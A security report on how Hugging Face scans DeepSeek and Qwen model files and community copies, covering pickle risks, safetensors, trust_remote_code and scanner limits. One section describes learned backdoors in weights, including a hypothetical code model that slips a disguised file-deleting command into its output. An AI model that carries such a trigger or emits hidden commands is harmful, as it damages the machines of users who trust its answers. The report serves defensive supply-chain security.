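# Security scan results for DeepSeek and Qwen model files and their community copies

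## How copies of DeepSeek and Qwen are published and scanned

DeepSeek and Qwen are families of large language models developed by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, respectively. Both companies release many of their models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the model on their own hardware. They publish these models on the Hub, Hugging Face's website for hosting models, datasets and small applications. Other users retrain, convert or compress the files and upload the results under their own names. Someone who searches the Hub for a Qwen model therefore finds Alibaba's release among a great many versions from unfamiliar uploaders.

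Some model file formats allow a file to run code on the computer that opens it. This code can do whatever the user could do, such as copy passwords or install a program for remote control. Hugging Face therefore runs uploaded files through several scanners and shows the results next to the files. The scanners search mainly for code and do not test how a model behaves once it runs. They therefore do not check for learned backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has trained into the weights and that a trigger in the input sets off.

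### Repositories and revisions

Each model on the Hub has a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history. The repository's name begins with the account that owns it, so Qwen/Qwen3-8B belongs to Alibaba's Qwen team and deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1 belongs to DeepSeek. Most of the repository is the checkpoint, the saved files of a trained model, which mostly contain its weights. Large models need many such files of several gigabytes each. A configuration file records the network's shape, such as its number of layers. Tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into tokens, the units the model processes, and a README describes the model. Some repositories also contain Python files, which developers add when a model has a new design that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, does not yet support.

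The Hub stores each repository in Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code. Whenever the owner changes something, Git records a commit. The state of the repository after that commit is called a revision, and Git identifies it by a hash, a string of characters computed from the contents. Most people request a repository by name, not by hash, and receive the newest revision, so two people who download the same model a week apart may get different files.

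A scan result applies only to the revision scanned, so a clean result does not cover files the owner adds later. For this reason, the security company Protect AI, whose scanner covers the Hub, counts model versions separately from repositories. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports 4.47 million unique model versions in 1.41 million repositories as of 1 April 2025, an average of a little over three versions per repository.

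### Official releases and community copies

An official release comes from the developer's own account. A community copy is any version that someone else uploads. A mirror is an unchanged copy of the original files. A fine-tune is a model that the uploader has trained further on new data, perhaps to make it better at medical questions or less likely to refuse requests. A conversion puts the same weights into another file format. A compressed version, called a quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits, so compression can let it run on an ordinary laptop instead of a specialist graphics card. Many uploaders convert and compress a model together, usually producing a GGUF file.

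Hugging Face sorts derived models somewhat differently. According to its *Changelog*, it added a filter in May 2026 that hides every "finetune, adapter, merge, and quantization". An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a base model, and a merge combines the weights of several models. The list doesn't include plain mirrors, which are the easiest copies to verify because each file's hash matches the developer's if the uploader changed nothing. Fine-tuning, merging and quantization (compression) all change the bytes, so comparing the resulting file with the original can't show that it is harmless.

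A compressed model file can be either an official release or a community copy, and the account name shows which. In early December 2026, Qwen's *Collections* page showed that the team had just published Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8, its own version of the model with weights stored in 8 bits.

Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day over the first seven months of the year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune builds, many of them of Qwen models. Many copies are therefore copies of other copies, with at least one other account between the user and Alibaba.

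Hugging Face's autumn report, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), followed on 30 November. A Chinese-language news summary of it, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), gives more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives. This agrees well with the earlier count, since four months at the earlier pace would add some 22,000 to 25,000 repositories. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) put the total much higher, at more than 300,000 derivatives of over 460 Qwen models, but that number may include copies on other sites, such as Alibaba's own model hub, ModelScope. Neither Constellation Research nor 凤凰网 gives an equivalent total for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are among the most popular on the Hub, and Hugging Face (2026) found that most of the trending models created in 2025 came from China or derived from a Chinese model.

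The Hub has too many repositories for anyone to inspect by hand. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the Hub gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year, or more than 6,000 a day. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories.

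### What happens when a file is loaded

To load a model, the Transformers library downloads the files, reads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape and fills in the weights. Filling in the weights involves deserialization, which rebuilds objects in memory from a saved file. The file format determines whether deserialization can run code.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train models, adopted it as the default for weights. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out in order, and those instructions can import and call functions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the danger by saving a sentence as a pickle, then using a tool called Fickling to insert a harmless call to exec, the Python function that runs text as code. When Python loads the file, the inserted code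 prints a message, and the original sentence still loads intact. The victim of a real attack would likewise get a working model and have no reason to suspect anything.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds raw numbers and a JSON header that describes them. It contains no instructions, so a program that loads it only has to copy the numbers into place.

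GGUF is a single-file format for running models locally. It holds the weights, metadata and often a chat template, a small program in the templating language Jinja that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. Düzgün explains that the local software applies this template to every prompt. JFrog (2025), a software-security company, classes pickle files as able to run code on loading and GGUF files as able to run it later, at the prediction stage, when the model is answering.

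Python files in a repository can also carry malicious code, whatever the format of the weights. Transformers runs them only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog found in November 2026. The configuration file of a fake Llama model pointed to the attacker's Python code, which would run before the library read any weights. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights, so a scanner that checks only weight files would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning for this second model, but it disabled all 13 repositories involved that day.

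### The scanners in order of arrival

Hugging Face began by scanning files with ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco's security group Talos. ClamAV compares files with signatures, which are patterns that researchers extracted from known malware. It is suited to ordinary threats, such as an infected Windows program in a model folder. It originally did little against malicious pickles, and Hugging Face acknowledged that it did not cover them.

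PickleScan is an open-source tool that, according to JFrog, Hugging Face built with Microsoft. Whenever someone uploads a pickle file, PickleScan reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the imports, which are the functions and classes the file would load from Python's libraries. The Hub displays this list beside the file and highlights entries that look suspicious. The method works because a pickle cannot define a new function and has to refer to an existing one by name. A reference to exec or to a command that starts other programs is a bad sign in a file of weights.

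The scan result is only as reliable as the lists of safe and unsafe imports it uses. Hugging Face maintains these lists on a "best-effort" basis, does not audit Python packages, and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". A dangerous function passes a blocklist until someone adds it to the list. The page also proposes a stricter allowlist, under which the Hub would flag any file with an import that the list did not expressly permit.

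Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, joined in October 2024. It covers the files of public repositories, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes its targets as exploits in pickle, in Keras (another library for neural networks) and in other formats. By April 2025 Protect AI had added checks for several more dangers:

- archives that write to the user's file system at load time
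- models in Joblib, a Python format related to pickle
- TensorFlow models with a backdoor in the structure of the network
- llamafiles, which combine a model and the program that runs it in one executable

Guardian also unpacks nested archives, because attackers can hide a payload under layers of compression. It assigns each finding a threat code. Some of its rules come from huntr, a programme that pays outside researchers for reports of new vulnerabilities. By then, huntr had received more than 200 reports on model files.

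Guardian treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code does, which explains many of the warnings users see. Protect AI argues that an attacker can make a harmful script look innocent, so inspecting the visible code proves little. Guardian therefore treats a legitimate model with an unusual but harmless custom component the same way as one that an attacker has prepared.

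Protect AI has since become part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The public database of Guardian's results, Insights DB, moved with it, as did huntr. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes both as parts of a licensed product called Prisma AIRS. Hugging Face still uses the old name, so a user who follows a "Protect AI" result on the Hub may reach a database that Palo Alto Networks hosts.

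JFrog's scanner followed on 4 March 2025 and handles code differently. It extracts any code it finds in a file, decompiles it into a readable form and analyses what it would do. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, this is meant to reduce false positives, harmless files that a scanner flags, since code inside model weights is often legitimate. JFrog also examines configuration files. The formats it covers include pickle and its relatives, TensorFlow, GGUF and ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries. It publishes an explanation of each type of threat, including for files that it has cleared.

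Later in 2025, Cisco extended ClamAV, the oldest scanner on the Hub, to recognise dangerous deserialization in common model files such as .pt and .pkl, which normally contain pickles. Under its agreement with Hugging Face, Cisco scans every public file uploaded to the Hub. The new detection at least partly closed the gap that had led Hugging Face to use PickleScan, and it added another independent check for malicious pickles. Cisco released the same detection free to all ClamAV users.

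The most recent addition, VirusTotal, dates from 23 October 2025. It collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs on files that people submit. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on the Hub's file pages, with a link to the full public report. The Hub sends VirusTotal a file's hash and retrieves any verdict on record, so a file has no verdict unless someone has already submitted that exact file. Plushcap's summary, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, overstates this by describing it as continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million model and dataset repositories.

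This is a serious limit for community copies, because changing a single byte changes the hash. The lookup is good at catching known malware that someone uploads again under a new name, and a mirror of an official Qwen file can inherit the verdict on the original. But the hash of a fine-tune or a newly made GGUF is not in VirusTotal's records, so the lookup is of little use for these files.

Hugging Face's documentation shows few changes to this line-up in 2026. The July 2026 copy of its *Malware Scanning* page lists pages for two outside scanners, Protect AI and JFrog, and none for Cisco or VirusTotal. The most recent entries in its *Changelog*, from November 2026, cover topics such as search and passkeys. According to a March 2025 copy of *Malware Scanning*, files were scanned "at each commit or when you visit a repository page", but the July 2026 copy mentions only commits. Hugging Face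 may have changed the practice or just shortened the sentence. If scans now run only at commits, a file that passed an earlier scan could keep its clean result after the scanning rules improve, until the owner commits again or someone orders a new scan.

All the outside companies sell security products. Protect AI automatically blocks threats for Guardian's paying customers, JFrog sells a proxy that blocks downloads of high-risk models, and Cisco lets Secure Access customers block models by threat, licence or country of origin. The free results on the Hub advertise these products, which is a reason for caution about any vendor's figures on its own accuracy or its rivals' mistakes. It also explains why the companies charge for blocking while the free service's documentation describes a warning, a difference users may not expect.

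### What the labels mean

The Hub shows scan results for each file. Hugging Face's documentation describes "ok" and "infected" badges, while outside scanners use their own labels. Insights DB classifies models as Safe, Unsafe or Suspicious, according to Palo Alto Networks, and anyone who disagrees with a finding can file a report there. Hugging Face links to a demonstration repository, mcpotato/42-eicar-street, where a file named danger.dat triggers the scanners so that users can see how they present a detection.

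"Safe" means that a scanner finished and none of its rules matched. How informative that is depends on the scanner and the file. A clean PickleScan result on a safetensors file provides almost no information, because there are no imports to list, and a clean VirusTotal result applies only to one exact sequence of bytes. "Unsafe" means that something in the file matched a rule for dangerous content, such as an import on the blocklist. "Suspicious" is the hardest label to interpret. With Guardian, it commonly means that the file can run code, whether or not the code is harmful.

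Scanners can also give different results for the same file even when they are all working correctly. PickleScan may flag a file because of a function's name and Guardian because the file could execute code, while JFrog may pass it because that code does something ordinary. A user who sees one warning among several passing results needs to find out which rule produced it.

A file with no badge has not passed a scan. Hugging Face gives three possible reasons for a missing badge: the scan is in progress, the file is waiting for one, or an error occurred. A scan can take up to a few minutes, so a missing badge probably doesn't indicate a problem if the file was uploaded the same day, but on a file from last year it points to an error.

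If a scanner finds any file unsafe, the Hub displays a warning for the whole repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". Removing the file creates a new commit but leaves the file in the earlier revision unless the owner also rewrites the history. Anyone who requests that revision by its hash can still download the file.

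## Official Qwen3: how safetensors keeps code out of the weights

Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes, in April 2025. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, has about 0.6 billion weights and few files, so its scan record is easy to check. Protect AI's *Qwen / Qwen3-0.6B*, an entry in Insights DB, labels the model Safe and dates the scan to 8 July 2025. The repository then held nine files:

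- model.safetensors, which contains the weights
- config.json and generation_config.json, which describe the network and its default settings for producing text
- tokenizer.json, tokenizer_config.json, vocab.json and merges.txt, the tokenizer files
- README.md and .gitattributes, a settings file for Git

None of these files is a pickle, a Python script or an archive. The closest thing to code in such a repository is the chat template, which developers often store in the tokenizer configuration. A scanner that looks for dangerous code therefore has very little to examine, and the Safe label depends mostly on the file formats Alibaba chose.

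Guardian scanned a later revision, which added a licence file, on 21 November 2025. Protect AI lists 20 revisions, 15 of which were never scanned. None of the commit messages mentions a change to the weights.

Palo Alto Networks' *Qwen / Qwen3-8B*, which covers a larger model, also dates its latest scan to 21 November 2025. It lists nothing under its headings for deserialization, backdoor and runtime threats, but it does not label the model "Safe". The result is probably clean, though this is weaker evidence than the label on the smaller model. Palo Alto Networks also records a scan of an earlier revision on 29 April 2025.

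Insights DB does not appear to have records for any Qwen generation after Qwen3, but the Hub itself marks the README, licence, configuration and chat template in Qwen's Qwen3.5-9B repository as Safe. Alibaba released the newest open weights, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Qwen's page for that model has a Safetensors tag, which identifies the file format and is not a scan result. The format alone, however, rules out the most common way of hiding code in weights.

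### The layout of a safetensors file

A safetensors file stores tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as lists (one-dimensional) or tables (two-dimensional). A language model's weights consist of hundreds of tensors or more, each with a name that the loading program uses to put it in the right place in the network.

*Crate safetensors*, the docs.rs documentation for the format's main library, describes a file with three parts. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, the length of the header. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a text format for structured data. The rest of the file contains the tensors' raw numbers.

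For each tensor, the header gives a data type, a shape and two offsets. The data type determines how many bytes each number takes, and the shape gives the size of each dimension. The offsets mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counted from the start of the data rather than the start of the file. The second offset is the position just after the tensor's last byte.

Suppose a file contains a single tensor named "w", with two rows and two columns, and the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each value is a 32-bit floating-point number (F32), which takes up 4 bytes, so the tensor needs 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. The header is:

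`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This text is 57 characters long, and the complete file is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes:

| Position in file | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–7 | `39 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 57 bytes long (39 in hexadecimal) |
| Bytes 8–64 | The JSON text above | Name, type, shape and offsets of the tensor |
| Bytes 65–80 | `00 00 80 3F` `00 00 00 40` `00 00 40 40` `00 00 80 40` | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

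A second tensor of two 16-bit numbers would add 4 bytes of data, with offsets 16 and 20. The Qwen3-0.6B weights follow the same pattern with a much longer header.

To load the file, a program reads the first 8 bytes to find where the header ends, which is at byte 64. It parses the JSON and checks that the offsets span exactly the number of bytes that the shape and data type require. Then it copies bytes 65 to 80 into memory as four numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* gives a header size limit of 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from filling memory during parsing.

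None of these steps runs anything from the file, whereas loading a pickle file can. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that attackers use a pickle instruction called REDUCE, which calls a function with given arguments. Safetensors has no equivalent instruction. If an attacker names a tensor "os.system", after the Python function that runs operating-system commands, the parser stores the text as a name. If the attacker puts a program in the data section, the parser reads its bytes as numbers, and the model most likely outputs nonsense.

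The safetensors format is too simple to describe how the network computes its output. A pickle, by contrast, can save an entire Python object, including references to the code that makes it work. For Qwen3, config.json gives the dimensions and the Transformers library supplies the code, so the user has to trust Transformers but needs no code from the model's repository.

### The 2023 security audit

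Safetensors is a simple format, but the code that parses it can still contain mistakes. In March 2023, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library for Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI. Two consultants spent a week reading the code, running automated analysis tools and writing tests that saved and reloaded randomly generated tensors.

*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings: none of high severity, three medium, three low, three informational and one of undetermined severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasises that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. EleutherAI helped commission the audit, but the full report is public and supports this summary.

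One of the medium findings was that the library checked for gaps between tensors but did not check that the last tensor ended where the file ended, so anyone could append more data. The auditors used this to make polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. One was both a safetensors file and a Keras model, so two programs could open the same file and load different models. A scanner that recognised only the safetensors part might have missed a dangerous Keras model. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data, so adding an 82nd byte to the example above would now cause an error.

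Another medium finding was an integer overflow. The library multiplied a tensor's dimensions to calculate its size, but a 64-bit integer returns to zero when it reaches 2^64. A header could therefore declare a shape of 2^32 by 2^32, which the library would calculate as zero numbers, and pass the size check with no data. A program that later tried to use the tensor would probably crash rather than let an attacker take over the machine, because the library is written in Rust, which stops a program when it tries to read outside an array. Hugging Face added a check for this overflow. The third medium finding was that the library had too few tests with deliberately malformed files.

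The auditors also found that different programs could read the same header differently. JSON's rules do not specify how to handle a name that appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, Python's built-in JSON parser kept the last entry, and a popular parser for the Go language kept the first. An attacker could use this to make one file show different tensors to different programs. Hugging Face clarified the documentation in response, which helps only if the developers of other parsers follow it.

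The finding of undetermined severity was about a script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. Conversion protects people who download the new file, but the script had to open the original pickle first. It did so without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code on the machine doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer described how an attacker could hijack the conversion service on the Hub through the same kind of unsafe loading. HiddenLayer still considered safetensors itself safe to load, as far as it knew.

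Dahlgren and colleagues counted nine of the ten issues as resolved by 26 April 2023. The tenth was that the library accepts tensors with no elements. Hugging Face kept this behavior because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. The audit covered a single version of Hugging Face's library, so it provides little evidence about later versions and does not cover the separate parsers that other developers have written.

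### Adoption, and the pickles left behind

The official Qwen3-0.6B repository contains only one copy of the weights, in safetensors. Many older repositories include the same weights in both safetensors and pickle, so the protection depends on which file the user's software opens.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined how older projects moved to the format. Its sample, drawn from August 2024 data, was 1,032 repositories that existed before safetensors appeared in September 2022 and that their owners had changed in 2024. Of the 4,889 commits involving model files in these repositories, 418, or about 9%, added safetensors files. Of those additions, 95.7% came from accepting a proposal by Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. After conversion, 98.7% of the repositories kept their old PyTorch files.

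Files saved with PyTorch's pickle-based function remained the most common type in this sample throughout the study period. But the sample includes only older projects, so it probably understates the use of safetensors among new models in 2024.

Anyone can ask the conversion tool to convert a public model, and the owner then decides whether to accept the new file. Casey and colleagues found that owners across the wider Hub had accepted 13.9% of the tool's proposals and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Some owners wanted to verify that the converted model behaved the same way, and others reported files that failed to load or models that performed worse. One developer said faster loading was a bigger attraction than security.

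An old pickle is less dangerous if the software ignores it. EleutherAI said in 2023 that Transformers already preferred safetensors files if the safetensors library was installed. PyTorch also now loads only weights by default and allows only functions on an allowlist, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. People who use older software, or programs that turn these protections off, can still load a pickle that runs code.

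On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced that the project had moved from Hugging Face to the foundation that also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) presents the move as a way to reduce security risks in distributing models. The move suggests that safetensors has become standard infrastructure, but it doesn't show what share of the Hub's models use the format today, and the 2024 percentages are too old to show that either.

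### Libraries that run code from metadata

A safetensors file can also carry metadata as pairs of text strings in its header, and most repositories have a separate config.json. A correct parser treats all of this as text, but the library that receives it may use it in a more dangerous way.

Unit 42 found this problem in three Python libraries, all of which used Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta, to build parts of a model from its metadata. Hydra's instantiate function reads the name of a Python class from the `_target_` entry and creates an object of that class, using any arguments in the configuration. A developer might use it to create a network layer of a certain size, but instantiate also accepts the name of any function. If the target is exec and the argument is a line of Python, Hydra runs the line. An attacker can therefore choose any function and arguments, as with pickle's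 REDUCE instruction, in a file that contains only text.

| Library | Developer | Location of the configuration | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | A YAML text file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | config.json, next to a safetensors file | 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | config.json or the safetensors header | June 2025 |

FlexTok is the clearest example of the format's limits, because an attacker could put the payload inside the safetensors file itself. The safetensors parser worked correctly. The library then converted a string from the header into Python data, using a function that cannot run arbitrary code, but passed the result to Hydra, which could run such code.

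The problem in NeMo dated back to at least 2020, and more than 700 models on the Hub used its format in January 2026. NVIDIA and Salesforce published high-severity vulnerability notices. Unit 42 warned all the developers in April 2025 and had found no attacks using these flaws by December.

Hydra's developers responded with a documentation warning and a blocklist of dangerous function names. The blocklist looks for exact matches, so Unit 42 could evade it by reaching the same function under another name. For example, Python's eval function is also available as enum.bltns.eval, because the standard enum module imports the module that contains it. NeMo's fix is stronger because it finds the function or class that a name refers to, then checks whether that object belongs to an approved module or is a subclass of an expected class. An alternative name for a dangerous function still resolves to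 the same forbidden module, so it fails the check.

These flaws do not affect the ordinary way of loading official Qwen3 models. Transformers reads simple values such as numbers and strings from config.json and passes them to classes its developers defined. The configuration cannot make Transformers call an arbitrary function unless the user enables another mechanism, such as Python code from the repository. A community copy that requires an unfamiliar library is harder to judge, since the library might handle the same metadata unsafely. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on the Hub. Almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, though Unit 42 did not say that all of these were vulnerable.

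Guardian can scan for this kind of attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a warning for models whose metadata contains Hydra targets with suspicious code that would run when the model loads. As of January 2026, the Hub made pickle imports easy to inspect but not this metadata, and it did not flag safetensors files as potentially unsafe. A user who relies only on the file extension could therefore miss a malicious configuration that a metadata scan would catch.

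### Harmful behaviour in harmless bytes

A file with no code can still contain a learned backdoor. In the small example above, changing the second number from 2 to 2.5 changes one byte, from 00 to 20. The header still matches the data and the file loads normally. A scanner cannot determine that 2 was the right value, because a single weight means nothing outside the network. Fine-tuning can change millions of weights in this way. Finding out whether those changes include a backdoor requires studying how the model behaves, and an ordinary test may never include the trigger. The empty "Backdoor Threats" heading in the Qwen3-8B record does not rule out a backdoor, because the check that Protect AI has described examines the structure of TensorFlow networks, not the learned weights.

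JFrog's *Model does not support code execution on load but contains suspicious code* gives a hypothetical example of how such a backdoor could be used to attack a computer. A user asks a code-writing model for a program that finds prime numbers. The model returns a plausible program with one extra line, which disguises a command to delete files as a list of character codes. If the application runs the model's answers automatically, it also runs the command. The weights could be in a valid safetensors file, since the dangerous text does not exist until the model writes it. Even a file whose hash matches Alibaba's could contain a backdoor, if the original did.

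## Official DeepSeek-R1: clean weights and Python code that must be trusted

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 uses the same network design as DeepSeek's earlier model V3, and its weights are in safetensors, as Qwen3's are. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1*, the record of an unchanged copy of the repository, lists 163 weight files and a Python file, configuration_deepseek.py, which has no counterpart in the Qwen3 repository. DeepSeek included Python because Transformers did not yet have code for this design. Anyone loading R1 with Transformers had to run DeepSeek's code on their own machine, so both the code and the weights had to be safe.

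### Two reviews from January 2025

Protect AI scanned R1 with Guardian as soon as the model appeared on the Hub. It announced that it had found no backdoors, remote code execution (a way for an outsider to run code on the user's machine) or other vulnerabilities in the published files. It also wrote that the accompanying Python raised no concerns at the time, but did not explain in the announcement how it had examined that code. Insights DB does not appear to have an entry for R1 itself.

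HiddenLayer published a manual review on 30 January. In it, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSh\*t*, reported nothing overtly malicious or suspicious in the official repository's code. They also compared R1's files with V3's and found that three had the same SHA-256 hash, which in practice means that they are identical:

- configuration_deepseek.py, which defines the network's settings
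- modeling_deepseek.py, which defines its layers and calculations
- model.safetensors.index.json, which records which weight file holds each tensor

The first two matches are useful evidence because anyone who had checked V3's Python code had also checked R1's. V3 came out in late December 2024, so that code had been public for more than three weeks when R1 was released. The third match shows only that the two models divide their tensors among files in the same way. The index contains no weight values, and R1's weights differ from V3's.

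Protect AI and HiddenLayer both cleared the official DeepSeek-R1, one by using a scanner and the other by reading the code. Both companies sell protection against dangerous models, so neither had much to gain from this result. However, "overtly" is a cautious qualifier, and both companies pointed out that DeepSeek could change the repository at any time.

### How trust_remote_code works

The trust_remote_code setting, which lets a repository's Python run, is off by default. Hugging Face advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. With the setting on, loading a model such as R1 goes roughly as follows:

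1. The user's program asks Transformers for the model by name, and Transformers downloads config.json.
2. Transformers looks in config.json for an entry called auto_map, which names the Python files and classes to use. In the Hugging Face copy of the configuration for an older DeepSeek model, one line reads `"AutoConfig": "configuration_deepseek.DeepseekConfig"`. This refers to the class DeepseekConfig in the file configuration_deepseek.py. Two more lines refer to classes in modeling_deepseek.py.
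3. Transformers checks whether the user has given permission. If not, it does not run the files.
4. With permission, it downloads the files, saves a copy in a cache folder and imports them. Importing a Python file runs every statement that is not inside a function, so a malicious line there takes effect immediately.
5. Transformers uses the imported classes to build the network, and only then fills in the weights from the safetensors files.
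6. Whenever the model processes a prompt, the functions in modeling_deepseek.py run again.

The code therefore runs before the library reads any weights, with all the permissions of the user's Python process. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined Hugging Face and four other model hubs and found that none fully isolates this code from the rest of the computer. Users have to isolate it themselves, for example by loading the model in a container with no access to their files or the internet.

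Reading the code first helps only if the same code then runs. A program that requests a model by name gets the newest revision, so the owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, can replace modeling_deepseek.py after a review. Siddiq and colleagues include such account theft among their threat scenarios because users are more willing to turn on trust_remote_code for a well-known developer. Hugging Face's verified badge confirms which organisation owns an account, not that anyone has audited the code.

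Model code changes after release, usually for ordinary reasons. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for one official DeepSeek repository shows an update to modeling_deepseek.py after a series of README edits. In the R1 repository, a Hugging Face employee proposed deleting four lines from that repository's copy of the file because they relied on a function that was no longer available. Both changes look harmless, but a malicious change would reach users in the same way.

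The remedy is to pin the revision by requesting it by its commit hash. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends this as an extra layer of security and shows how to pass the hash along with trust_remote_code. Pinning keeps the code from changing but doesn't make it safe, so someone still has to read the code in that revision. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers often confuse the two settings and believe that pinning a revision also grants trust, or the reverse. Other developers thought that trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read metadata.

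Two flaws reported in 2026 show that leaving trust_remote_code off has not always been enough. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a bug in Transformers 5.2.0 that affected LightGlue, a model for matching images. When loading a LightGlue model, Transformers used the trust_remote_code value in the repository's config.json even if the user had set it to False, so an attacker could turn the setting on for the victim. The general loading function also chooses the model type from config.json, so an attacker could, in principle, have labeled a repository with a DeepSeek name as a LightGlue model.

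The other flaw is less serious. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes an optional file, custom_generate/generate.py, with which a repository can change how a model produces text. Transformers saved this file in its cache before asking for permission. It did not run the file without permission, but the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused, and a later, trusted load might have used it. CERT/CC knew of no fix on 1 September 2026. Its first notice lists versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected, but another version of the text lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, so users near either end of these ranges can't be sure whether their version is affected.

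### Which DeepSeek models still need the setting

R1 and V3 no longer need trust_remote_code in Transformers. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3*, the library has included code for V3 since 28 March 2025, and the example on that page loads R1 without the setting. The same code runs both models, but their weights differ, so the release note, Hugging Face's *Deepseek v3 (based on 4.50.3)*, is not strictly correct in describing the new model as "also known as DeepSeek R1". Transformers users therefore had to trust DeepSeek's Python for a little over two months.

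Many people may have kept trusting the repository's Python code. In May 2026, more than a year later, R1 still had the custom_code tag on the Hub, and the sample commands on its page still included trust_remote_code=True, as did the commands for V3 on DeepSeek's page. A user who copies these commands allows the repository's Python code to run, although recent versions of Transformers have their own code for these models and work without the setting.

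DeepSeek's later language models follow the same pattern and eventually get built-in support. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2* loads the experimental V3.2 model without the trust_remote_code setting. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* dates support for V4 to 2 May 2026, and by August DeepSeek's page for V4-Pro had no custom_code tag and no trust_remote_code in its commands. Other instructions can be slower to change. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* includes a command for converting the smaller V4-Flash that pins a commit hash, as it should, but also turns on trust for remote code.

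V4 still comes with some Python scripts, which DeepSeek supplies in place of a chat template. Users who want them must import them by hand. The trust_remote_code setting has no effect on these scripts because the user's own program runs them. A careful user would read them first, as with any other downloaded program.

DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images of documents, is the clearest case of a later release that needs the setting. Its repository contains five Python files, about 180 kilobytes in total, and in August 2026 the Hub still tagged it as custom_code. DeepSeek's instructions set trust_remote_code=True twice, once for the tokenizer and once for the model. The second command also limits Transformers to safetensors weights, which blocks code in the weight files but not in the Python files. The model had about 2.4 million downloads in one month. Some of these users may have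 avoided DeepSeek's Python by running the model in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, which has supported DeepSeek-OCR since October 2025. The vLLM commands on the model's page do not enable trust_remote_code.

### Scan records for other official releases

Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-OCR* lists six revisions, four of which Guardian scanned between 22 October and 21 November 2025. Guardian never scanned the first, the initial release, but this matters little because the later revisions changed only the README and left the Python the same. A more serious limit is that the entry gives dates but no verdict, so it doesn't show whether Guardian found the code safe.

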